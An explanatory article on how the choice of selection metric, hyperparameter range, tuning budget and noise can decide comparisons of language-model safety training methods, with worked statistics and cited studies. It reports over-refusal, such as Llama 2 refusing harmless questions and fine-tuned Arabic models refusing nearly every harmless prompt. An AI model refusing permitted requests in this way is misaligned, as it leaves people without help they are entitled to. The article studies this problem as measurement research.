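# How the score used to pick a model biases comparisons of safety training methods

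## What is compared, and why one model gets picked

Safety training is further training that developers give a language model, after it has learned to write and follow instructions, so that it refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or loses dangerous knowledge. Researchers usually compare methods by training models with each one at several settings, using a single score to pick one model per method, and then comparing the chosen models. But making a model safer usually makes it somewhat less helpful. Any score that chooses between a safer model and a more helpful one has to give some weight to each quality, and a different weighting may put a different method ahead.

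### Kinds of safety training

Fine-tuning on refusals is the simplest kind of safety training. Researchers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model until it produces such refusals itself. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Consistency training aims to make a model behave the same whether or not a request comes with irrelevant cues. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the model answers a plain request, then learns to give that same answer when the request arrives inside a jailbreak. A jailbreak is text written to talk a model out of refusing.

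Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, which is to erase the influence of a chosen "forget set" of data while keeping the model useful for everything else. A separate "retain set" helps preserve and check that usefulness.

### Why safety needs a second score

Any of these methods can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, often ones that merely look harmful. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model that refuses every prompt would be harmless but useless. They wrote 250 harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. When asked "Where can I buy a can of coke?", Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, warned about illegal substances. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), it fully refused 38% of the harmless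 questions. A model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so they added 200 unsafe ones.

Training can quickly make a model refuse almost everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that handle Arabic on refusals alone, and measured during training how often each model refused harmless and harmful Arabic prompts. ALLaM initially refused 19.3% of the harmless prompts and 86.0% of the harmful ones. After five training steps (each step adjusts the model once, here using 32 examples), it refused 30.0% and 92.3%. After ten, it refused 99.9% and 100%. Fanar and Llama-3-8B also passed 80% refusal of harmless prompts by step 10, and the two Qwen models did so by step 30. By step 100 all five of these over-refusing models refused every harmful prompt, so they have the best results in the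 study if only harmful prompts are counted.

After ten training steps, the larger Qwen model refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones. After twenty more steps, with nothing else changed, it refused 85.4% of harmless prompts. The ten-step results almost match those of the recipe finally chosen for this model, a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers (92.4% and 18.6%).

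So a comparison needs two scores. The safety score is the percentage of safety test items that a model handles safely. When the items are attacks, this equals 100 minus the attack success rate. The helpfulness score is either the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers or its percentage accuracy on a test of general ability.

Both papers use imprecise measures of safety. Zbib and colleagues count refusals of harmful prompts, but a response that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. Their annotators sorted 44 such responses and found that 25 helped with the harm, 9 mixed refusal with leaks, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a safety metric that counts a polite refusal as safe. Because this metric cannot detect over-refusal, the paper also reports an over-refusal rate.

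Refusing more often does not always make a model safer, either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found practically no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. But the 21 models differ in their data and training, and some are probably bad at telling the two kinds of request apart. The trade-off appears when one starts from a given model and varies the strength of its safety training, as the Arabic runs do.

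It can also show up between one company's successive models, though on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published both rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and four related models, tested without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, the best result of the five. It also had the lowest share of harmless responses to harmful requests, at 94.67%, while the others ranged from 96.34% to 97.09%. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank first in a table that showed only the first rate and last in a table that showed only the second.

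### From one method to many models

A method is a recipe that can yield many different models. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers fix before a training run, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model) or the strength of a penalty. A configuration is one choice of values for a method's hyperparameters, together with the model it produces. In a sweep, researchers train many configurations of a method to compare them.

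Zbib and colleagues varied the training mixture from 70 helpful examples for every 30 refusals (70/30) to 95 for every 5 (95/5). The table shows four of the mixtures they tried on ALLaM, plus the model before this training. The safety score here is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, and the helpfulness score is 100 minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

| ALLaM | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
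|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.64 | 86.20 |
| 70/30 | 71.89 | 94.74 |
| 85/15 | 75.88 | 94.34 |
| 90/10 | 75.75 | 94.82 |
| 95/5 | 82.35 | 92.42 |

These can be plotted as five points, with helpfulness increasing to the right and safety increasing upward, so the top right corner is best. One configuration dominates another when it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. ("Weakly dominates" also allows ties on every score.) The starting model is low and fairly far right. The 95/5 point is well above it and slightly further right, so 95/5 dominates the starting model. The other three points form a band along the top, further left. The 90/10 point is to the right of 70/30 and very slightly above it, so it dominates 70/30. The 85/15 and 90/10 points almost touch, and each is ahead on one score.

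That leaves 95/5, 90/10 and 85/15, which form the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations in a sweep that no other configuration dominates. The sweep also included 75/25 and 80/20, but 90/10 dominates both. The exact membership of the frontier is uncertain, because 90/10 beats 70/30 on safety by only 0.08 points and the sampling error on these safety scores is more than a point. The frontier's broad shape is more certain, since going from 95/5 to 90/10 gains 2.4 points of safety and loses 6.6 of helpfulness.

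Dominance rules out the poor configurations, but choosing among the remaining three requires a selection metric, the single number or rule used to pick one configuration from a sweep. Zbib and colleagues considered only configurations that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, then picked the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. On these figures, that rule picks 95/5. With a 94% threshold, it would pick 85/15, which is about six and a half points less helpful. Zbib and colleagues call the 90% threshold illustrative and leave the real target to whoever deploys the model. Other researchers average the two scores, using either a weighted average or the harmonic mean, known as an F1-style score.

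The reporting metric is the number or numbers readers use to compare the picked models, and it may differ from the selection metric. Some papers report both scores, and others report one figure. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives refusal rates and also summarizes each method with an F1 score. That score combines precision and recall, treating refusal as the detection of a harmful request. It is not the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness.

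Researchers should also pick a configuration on validation data and report results on test data that played no part in the choice, because the top scorer among many noisy results probably had some luck. Irpan and colleagues do this in their jailbreak experiments, picking on one pair of benchmarks and reporting on four other test sets. Zbib and colleagues kept their Arabic test prompts out of training, but they appear to have used the same prompts for picking and reporting. They did repeat the picked configurations with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. Fanar's safety score was 90.0 in the original run and averaged 89.95 over three runs, which is slightly below the threshold its configuration had met to be picked.

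### Why researchers keep only one

Researchers could publish every configuration, and Irpan and colleagues do plot all their jailbreak runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash in an appendix, but a full set of results is harder to fit in the main part of a paper. If a paper compares five methods on four starting models, with ten configurations each, a table of every configuration has 200 rows. Picking one model for each method and starting model cuts that to 20.

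Deployment also requires a developer to pick one model from the frontier, and the choice depends on the job. Zbib and colleagues contrast an assistant that must stay helpful on sensitive but legitimate questions, where over-refusal matters most, with content moderation, where missing a harmful prompt may matter more.

Cost is probably the main reason one model gets picked. Automatic tests are cheap enough to run on a full sweep. The Arabic study covers 130 training runs with 12,077 prompts each, which gives an automatic judge nearly 1.6 million responses to label. Human labelling would be too expensive at that scale. For *XSTest*, three authors labelled the responses to 450 prompts from five model set-ups by hand. With two labels per response, that took 4,500 labels, without any sweep over learning rates. Outside attack testing costs even more. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, spent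 roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with software exploits, and a second firm ran over 6,700 prompts. It is hard to imagine anyone paying for that at every point of a sweep.

Researchers run the resource-intensive tests only on the picked models, so the choice of model also affects later results. The Arabic study used extra seeds and tested on Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, only for the picked mixtures. It then applied DPO to those same models. When Irpan and colleagues combined two forms of consistency training, they likewise used the settings that had come out best for each form alone. With a different selection metric, all of this later work could have used other models.

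The choice of score matters because often no method beats its rival at every setting. *STAR-S* (2026) plots two other safety training methods at opposite ends of the trade-off. STAR-1 seldom over-refuses but holds up poorly against jailbreaks, while RealSafe-R1 resists them well but over-refuses often. Neither is better on both counts, so the winner depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each failure.

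The larger Qwen model in the Arabic study is an example of this. Fine-tuning on the selected mixture gave it a safety score of 92.4 and a helpfulness score of 81.4. Adding DPO made it more helpful and less safe. Two versions of DPO, which differ in the answer pairs they use for harmless prompts, were tested. V1 scored 90.5 on safety and 85.2 on helpfulness, and V2 scored 89.5 and 86.3. Suppose the rule is to pick the most helpful model above some minimum safety score. With a minimum of 92, the rule picks fine-tuning alone. With a minimum of 90 it picks DPO V1, and with 85 it picks DPO V2. The three models and their test results are the same each time, so the winner changes only because the minimum does.

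## Running the sweep: settings, tuning budget and noise

Before picking a model, researchers decide which hyperparameters to vary, over what range, with how many configurations and seeds, and on which prompts to score the results. Any of these decisions can determine which method wins, because researchers can only select from the models that were trained.

### Which hyperparameters to vary

Many training methods are designed to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the model they started from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, maximizes a reward minus β times a penalty. The reward estimates how much people would like an answer, and the penalty measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model. DPO has a β with a similar role. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point. When the training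 data teach refusal, lowering β usually makes the model safer but also makes it refuse more harmless requests, which moves it along the frontier.

With β fixed, training optimizes for the same compromise between the two goals at every learning rate. If the rate is too low, training stops short of that compromise, and if it is too high, training damages the model. The rates that work tend to give similar results. A sweep over learning rate alone, such as the one Irpan and colleagues ran for consistency training, may therefore show only a small part of a method's frontier.

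Suppose a method is tested with a strong penalty at three learning rates, giving safety and helpfulness scores of 84 and 90, 85 and 89, and 83 and 88. Weaker penalties, which nobody tried, would have given 91 and 83, or 95 and 72. A rival method scores 90 and 82. The rival looks safer in the published results, but the untried setting with scores of 91 and 83 would have beaten it on both.

The roles of these settings overlap. In a fixed number of steps, a higher learning rate also moves the model further from its starting point, so varying it can trace part of the frontier too. So can varying other settings, such as the share of refusals in the Arabic training mixtures. For a fair comparison, each method's sweep should include at least one setting that moves the model a long way along the trade-off.

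### How the range can decide the winner

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that the range of values searched can decide a comparison. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared two optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, which are rules for turning a model's errors into updates of its weights, and tuned only the learning rate. One grid had nine values (1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40) and the other had four (10, 20, 30 and 40). They ran ten replicates for each pairing of optimizer and grid, 40 runs in all. Nesterov came out ahead on the nine-value grid, and Heavy Ball came out ahead on the four-value grid.

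Both grids look reasonable, and the larger contains the smaller. Apart from noise, neither optimizer can do worse with the five extra values, so the reversal means that Nesterov gained more from them. A reader who saw only one grid couldn't tell that the ranking depends on which grid is used.

Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception", and it can happen without bad intent. Running more replicates doesn't fix it. A significance test checks whether the gap between two sets of runs is larger than chance would produce, given the settings the researchers searched. It doesn't account for how they chose those settings, which wasn't by random draw from a known distribution. Both grids can therefore give significant results that contradict each other.

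Their defence is to split the trials of a random search into groups, draw a conclusion from each group separately, and accept only a conclusion that all the groups share. They tested a looser version on an image classifier, with 200 runs for each of three optimizers, by drawing 10,000 small subsamples and counting how often each conclusion came up. In 78.8% of subsamples, the conclusion was that plain gradient descent does not beat Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step sizes. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the threshold is 75% agreement, but at 80% no conclusion is accepted. The strict version is formally guaranteed not to support opposite conclusions if search time is bounded and the search ranges don't differ too much, but the conclusion it supports may still be false. Anyone with saved results from a random sweep can run this kind of check without training anything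 new.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, suggest that the search range may be the most important single factor behind published rankings of optimizers, which had long been in dispute. They reproduced part of *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark whose comparisons tuned only the learning rate. With that protocol, Adam did worse than the Momentum optimizer on an image task. When they tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam did better than Momentum, which did better than plain gradient descent.

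Adam's ε was among the added hyperparameters. It is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and most papers leave it at 10⁻⁸. But with a very large ε, Adam behaves almost exactly like Momentum, so a fully tuned Adam cannot do worse than Momentum. Across four tasks, the best values of ε for the adaptive optimizers spanned ten orders of magnitude. Choi and colleagues conclude that Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε are best treated as two different optimizers. By the same reasoning, "DPO at β = 0.1" and "DPO with β tuned" are different methods, and a result for the first is weak evidence about the second.

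This also gives readers a quick way to check the tuning in safety training papers. If a method adds a penalty to a simpler method, setting the penalty to zero gives the simpler method. With enough tuning, the version with the penalty should never do clearly worse on the score used for tuning. If it does, the sweep was too small or left out values near zero.

A search range that suits one method may not suit another, since settings with the same name can have different units and different best values. Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own range. They began with a wide search, narrowed it, and checked that the best values lay away from the edges, because a best value at the edge suggests that a better one lies outside the range. They searched most settings on a logarithmic scale, which puts as many trials between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

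Language model fine-tuning has the same problem. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights, and researchers have proposed many variants of it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares them at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a test of school mathematics, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times larger, so it can learn at rates where plain LoRA barely learns. But when each method used its best rate, plain LoRA scored higher than most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retunes ten LoRA methods and similarly concludes that badly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress.

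None of these studies is about safety, and each measures only one score. The problem is probably worse with two scores, because a narrow range of settings can miss the safe end of one method's frontier and the helpful end of another's.

### How many trials each method gets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares a narrow search range for an optimizer with a broad one that contains it. With unlimited trials the broad range can't do worse, but with a limited number either may do better, because a broad search uses many of its trials on poor settings.

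The number of hyperparameters also affects how thoroughly a sweep can tune a method. A sweep of 27 trials, the size used in the OpenUnlearning benchmark, can test 27 values of one hyperparameter, but only three values each of three hyperparameters if it tries every combination. *DeepOBS* recommends equal computing budgets when methods differ in this way. This is fair because a user with that budget would face the same difficulty, but it doesn't show which method is best when tuned well. A paper should state whether it compares methods under equal budgets or when each is tuned well.

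One can also report how the result changes with the budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best validation score after n trials, for each n up to the number actually run. If the trials come from random search, the chance that all n of them score at most v is the chance that one does, raised to the power n:

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ

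The scores from a finished sweep supply an estimate of the right-hand side, so the curve needs no further training.

Suppose two invented methods each get five random trials. Method A scores 70, 72, 75, 80 and 88 on the selection metric, and method B scores 78, 79, 79, 80 and 81. To estimate A's best score with a budget of two trials, one can average the better score in each of the ten possible pairs of its scores. The better score is 88 in four pairs, 80 in three, 75 in two and 72 in one, so the average is 81.4.

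| Trials | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 81.0 |

B is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and A is better for everyone else. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. To sort film reviews by sentiment, they ran 50 random trials of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and 50 of a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score below about ten trials, and the network had the higher score with more. In a second comparison, the preferred way of representing words changed twice as the budget grew from under two hours to ten days.

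The original formula tends to give estimates that are too low because it effectively lets the same trial be drawn more than once. For method A, it gives 80.5 after two trials and 85.0 after five. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves the bias and gives the corrected formula used in the table. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 trials, the biased estimate ranked two document classifiers in the wrong order.

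They also tested the bootstrap, a common way of putting error bars on these curves by resampling the finished trials. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20, even with 50 trials to resample. The best setting that exists is usually not among the finished trials, and resampling can't add it. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) later derived exact confidence bands for the whole curve in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, because single curves drawn from too little data can contradict each other without any warning sign.

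To plot the best score against tuning budget, researchers need a single score to rank the trials, so in safety training they must first combine safety and helpfulness. Different selection metrics can give different curves from the same trials, and the budget at which one method overtakes another may change with the metric.

### What careful tuning did to preference training

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) points out that papers on new preference methods use different base models, data and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to test eight direct alignment algorithms (DPO and its relatives, which need no separate reward model). Every method started from a model fine-tuned on instructions and was run in at least 24 configurations,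 which crossed at least six values of β with four learning rates.

Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β, so the researchers added one. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, they measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference. They kept the learning rate that had worked best at β = 1 and then tuned β. This raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points to 90.2% and ASFT's by 43.4 points to 87.2%. Tuning β therefore reduced the gap between the two methods from 39.4 points to 3.0.

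The other six methods had win rates between 91.2% and 92.6% on this task. On a broader set of instructions, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the eight methods again did about equally well, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

The title slightly overstates the result, however. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one difference remained after tuning, between pairwise and pointwise methods. The four pairwise methods train on the gap between the better and worse answer, while the four pointwise methods push each answer up or down separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. A test over all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four gave p = 0.014, about one in 70. The separation also held on a different model with 7 billion parameters. It held for the average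 of each method's three best configurations as well, so a single lucky run can't explain it.

Equal and thorough tuning thus removed some differences and confirmed another. The study shows how large an untuned setting's effect can be, but it measured answer quality and not refusals, so it doesn't show that safety training methods would converge in the same way. The β values also weren't fully comparable across methods. In methods built around a reference model, a high β keeps the model close to that reference. ORPO and ASFT don't use a reference model, and their β only limits the size of the updates.

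### Noise, and why the winner looks too good

Even a well-designed sweep produces noisy scores. Suppose a model would handle a share p of all possible safety prompts safely, and researchers test it on n prompts drawn at random. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts, so it falls to 2 points with 400 prompts and 1 point with 1,600.

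Picking the best score turns this random error into a bias. If 27 configurations all have a true score of 80, and each measured score has an independent standard error of about 4 points, the highest will on average be about two standard errors too high, at 88. With five configurations, the expected excess is about 1.2 standard errors, or 4.7 points. A method that gets 27 trials therefore starts with a lead of more than 3 points over one that gets five, from luck alone. This is another reason to give methods equal numbers of trials.

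The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because researchers normally test every configuration on the same prompts. If the set contains many hard attacks, all the scores fall together, and an error that every configuration shares doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 8 points to about 5.7. At a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 4 points. Real differences between configurations usually shrink it too, because the winner is then selected partly for being better.

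Fresh test prompts remove the bias. The luck that helped a configuration win on the validation prompts doesn't carry over to new ones, so its new score is roughly as likely to be too low as too high. The new score still has a standard error of 4 points with 100 fresh prompts. Fresh prompts also can't correct a bad choice. If noise led to picking the third-best configuration, the test score will be an unbiased estimate of that configuration's performance.

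Validation and test prompts don't correct for luck in training. Two runs with the same settings and different seeds give different models. A lucky run is a better model on any prompts, but somebody else who follows the recipe won't get that luck. Suppose scores vary by 3 points across seeds and the prompt error is 4 points with 100 prompts. A single run then measures the recipe with an error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Using 1,600 prompts reduces this to about 3.2 points, while running three seeds on the original 100 prompts reduces it only to about 4.4, if the seeds share the same prompt error. So at this size it is better to add prompts first, and then seeds.

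Since full sweeps with several seeds take a lot of compute, a sensible compromise is to run each configuration once, retrain the few best with new seeds, and pick from their averages. The final picks then need retraining with fresh seeds for the reported scores, because the second round of picking also favours lucky seeds.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this "winner's curse" in searches over prompts instead of training runs. They distinguish the winner's performance on the data used to choose it from how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying would do on new data, which is usually what readers want to know. Their method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of test items not used in the search. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, weights the candidates using one part, scores them on the other, and averages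 the results. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, reporting the winner's own score could overstate performance and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

SIREN estimates a weighted average of the candidates' scores rather than the score of the picked model, because its statistical theory requires smooth weights instead of a hard choice of the best candidate. In the main experiments, a candidate that scores 0.9 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.8. The estimate is therefore close to an unweighted average over the shortlist, which may be well below the score of the model a developer would deploy. For a comparison of safety training methods, a plain split into validation and test prompts is simpler and measures the picked model's score more directly, as long as there are enough prompts for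 both.

The validation set also needs enough prompts to measure both safety and helpfulness. With 1,000 attacks and 50 borderline harmless questions, the choice between similarly safe configurations would depend mostly on noise in the helpfulness score.

### Picking a configuration with a guarantee

Testing the chosen model on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Another family of methods accounts for uncertainty when choosing the model. These methods suit threshold rules such as "at most 10% of attacks may succeed". The basic version comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). It needs a finite list of candidates, a calibration set of prompts not used in training, a limit α on the true failure rate, and a tolerated probability δ of certifying a candidate that exceeds that limit.

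For each candidate, the procedure starts from the assumption that the true failure rate is above α, and asks how surprising the calibration results would then be. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the calculation with a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. With m prompts and an observed failure rate r below α, it is

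p-value = exp(−2m(α − r)²)

A small p-value is evidence that the candidate meets the limit. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one over the limit passes by chance, so the procedure also has to correct for the number of candidates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, accepts a candidate only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. The accepted candidates form a certified set, and the researcher may pick any of them, for example the most helpful. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate in the set has a true failure rate above α.

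For 27 configurations, α = 10% and δ = 10%, the p-value has to be at most 0.1/27, or about 0.0037. With 1,000 calibration prompts, a configuration passes if at most 4.7% of the attacks succeed. With 100 prompts, no configuration can pass, even if every attack fails. This is partly because Hoeffding's bound is loose. If each outcome is either safe or unsafe, one can calculate the exact binomial probability instead, which allows up to two successful attacks in 100.

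Ordinary threshold picking would accept an observed rate of 9.9%, but the guarantee requires one no higher than 4.7%. This stricter cutoff may exclude configurations that are in fact safe enough and more helpful.

Pareto Testing tries to reduce the statistical power lost to testing many configurations when there are several scores. It uses one part of the calibration data to find the Pareto frontier and rank the configurations on it from most to least likely to meet the limit. On the other part, it tests them in that order, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) describes the same steps for an audio application. Finally, Pareto Testing keeps the certified configurations that are also Pareto-optimal on the remaining scores, such as helpfulness.

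The procedure needs no correction for the number of candidates, because the order is fixed before anyone looks at the second part. To certify anything unsafe, it must first pass the earliest unsafe configuration in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, one early failure ends the search, so safe configurations later in the order go untested. Even though the split leaves only 500 of the 1,000 prompts for testing, the cutoff in the example is 5.2%, against 4.7% for the simpler method. The advantage grows with the number of candidates, since the simpler method's cutoff falls to about 3.2% for 1,000 of them.

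Farzaneh and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs*, replace the single line with a graph of which configurations are likely to be more reliable than others. They infer the graph from prior knowledge and held-out data. In their experiments, the method explored candidates more efficiently than both older methods. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of certified configurations that break the limit. A developer who deploys one model from the certified set may care more about whether that model is safe than about the average over the set.

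Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, cover two further extensions. Adaptive testing collects calibration results step by step and can stop early, which reduces the number of labels needed. Another method combines many labels from an automatic judge with a smaller number of trusted ones, so that the judge's errors don't invalidate the guarantee. This could suit safety tests, where automatic judges label most responses.

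The monograph is about settings that developers can change after training, such as safety filters and decision thresholds, because retraining a large model for every candidate is too expensive. But the procedure starts from a fixed list of candidates, so a lab that has already fine-tuned a sweep of models can treat each one as a candidate and apply the same test.

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't extend to new kinds of jailbreak. It also covers only the models that were tested, so a new run with another seed needs a new test. Even within these limits, the picked configuration may not be the best one, and it may sometimes fail. Its helpfulness score can still be too high if the researcher used the same data to choose the most helpful member of the certified set. The method also takes α as an input, so the choice of limit can still decide the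 winner, as it did for the larger Qwen model.

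## Rules for picking one model: F1-style scores, weights and thresholds

After a sweep, every configuration has a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, and a selection metric ranks the pairs (s, h). The usual rules are the weighted score, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean (the F1-style score) and the threshold rule. None of them ranks a configuration above one that dominates it, so they differ only in how they trade safety against helpfulness.

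The exchange rate is how many points of lost helpfulness one more point of safety makes up for under a given rule. For a formula, it equals the rate at which the score rises with s divided by the rate at which it rises with h. For the harmonic mean, these rates are 2h²/(s + h)² and 2s²/(s + h)², so the exchange rate is (h/s)².

An equal-score line joins all the pairs of helpfulness and safety scores that a rule ranks equally. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the exchange rate is how far left the line moves for each point it rises.

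| Rule | What it maximizes | Equal-score lines | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | ws + (1 − w)h | Parallel straight lines | w/(1 − w) |
| Geometric mean | √(sh) | Curves that bulge towards the origin | h/s |
| F1-style score | 2sh/(s + h) | Curves that bulge more sharply | (h/s)² |
| Threshold rule with a safety floor t | h, among models with s ≥ t | Vertical lines above the floor | 0 above the floor |

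With a weighted score, the researcher's choice of w determines how much safety offsets a loss of helpfulness, and the ratio is the same whatever the configurations' scores. At a w of 0.5, one point on either measure offsets one point on the other. At a w of 0.8, one point on the measure weighted by w offsets four points on the other. With a safety floor, a model below the floor is rejected however helpful it is, and safety above the floor doesn't count. Researchers can also put the floor on helpfulness and pick the safest model that meets it.

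*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) lists the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means as power means with exponents 1, 0 and −1. With equal weights, the exchange rate for exponent p is (h/s)^(1−p), so a lower exponent gives more weight to whichever of s and h is lower. As p approaches −∞, the power mean approaches the minimum, which ignores the higher score.

### What the F1-style score treats as balanced

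The F1-style score, which papers often describe as a measure of balance, trades safety for helpfulness one for one only where the two are equal. At a safety score of 95 and a helpfulness score of 75, one more point of safety is worth (75/95)², or about 0.62 points of helpfulness. At 60 for safety and 90 for helpfulness, it is worth (90/60)², or 2.25 points. The F1-style score therefore contains a value judgement that the lower score deserves more attention, and the strength of that judgement changes from one configuration to the next.

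Another way to write the score makes the judgement easier to see:

F1-style score = (s + h)/2 − (s − h)²/(2(s + h))

The F1-style score is the plain average of the safety and helpfulness scores minus a penalty for imbalance. In one experiment, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model only on safe answers to harmful requests. The model scored 97.91 on safety and 43.52 on helpfulness. The average is 70.7 and the penalty is 10.5, so the F1-style score is 60.3. When half the training examples were harmless requests that look harmful, the scores were 95.62 and 72.27. The penalty fell to 1.6, and the F1-style score rose to 82.3.

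However, equal scores on two tests don't mean a model is equally good at two things, because each score depends on how hard its test is. Suppose a model scores (95, 75) with ordinary harmful requests, and its safety score falls to 60 when researchers switch to stronger jailbreaks. The exchange rate for that model rises from 0.62 to 1.56, even though neither the model nor anyone's opinion about how much safety matters has changed.

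A weighted harmonic mean, 1/(α/s + (1 − α)/h), lets researchers favour one score. The weighting multiplies the exchange rate between the two scores by α/(1 − α), but the rate still varies with (h/s)².

### Which criticisms of the F-measure apply

The ordinary F1 score, also called the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If refusing counts as detecting a harmful request, recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. This is the same as the safety score when safe handling means refusal. Precision is the share of refused requests that were harmful. Helpfulness on harmless requests is what statisticians call specificity, which is different from both precision and recall.

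The difference matters because precision depends on the mix of test prompts. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful prompts and answer 80% of harmless ones. With 100 prompts of each kind, it refuses 90 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, so its precision is 81.8% and its F1 is 85.7. With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it refuses 90 harmful and 200 harmless ones, so its precision is 31.0% and its F1 is 46.2. The harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness is 84.7 in both cases.

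A paper may call the F1-style score "F1". Li and colleagues, for example, report "precision", "recall" and "F1", but they define precision as 1 minus the average over-refusal rate. Readers can't compare their F1 with an F1 based on true precision.

Some well-known objections to the F-measure don't apply to the F1-style score. One is that F1 ignores true negatives, which here are harmless requests that the model answers. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, illustrate the problem with three sets of results on 1,000 items, 300 of them in the class of interest. All three have the same F1. Treating the items as 300 harmful and 700 harmless requests gives these scores:

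| Safety | Helpfulness | Precision | F1 of precision and recall | F1-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 84.5 |
| 65.0 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| 93.3 | 78.9 | 65.4 | 76.9 | 85.5 |

The F1-style score separates the three because it includes the answered harmless requests directly.

Powers also objects that F1 rewards guessing the more common class. A language program that always labels "water" a noun gets 100% recall and about 90% precision, because the word is a noun about 90% of the time. Similarly, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 94.7 on a test set in which 90% of the prompts are harmful, but its F1-style score is 0 because its helpfulness is 0.

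Other criticisms do apply. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that the F-measure is also a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the method under evaluation. They argue that the weights should come from the problem and the user instead. The same algebra works for safety and helpfulness:

F1-style score = [h/(s + h)] × s + [s/(s + h)] × h

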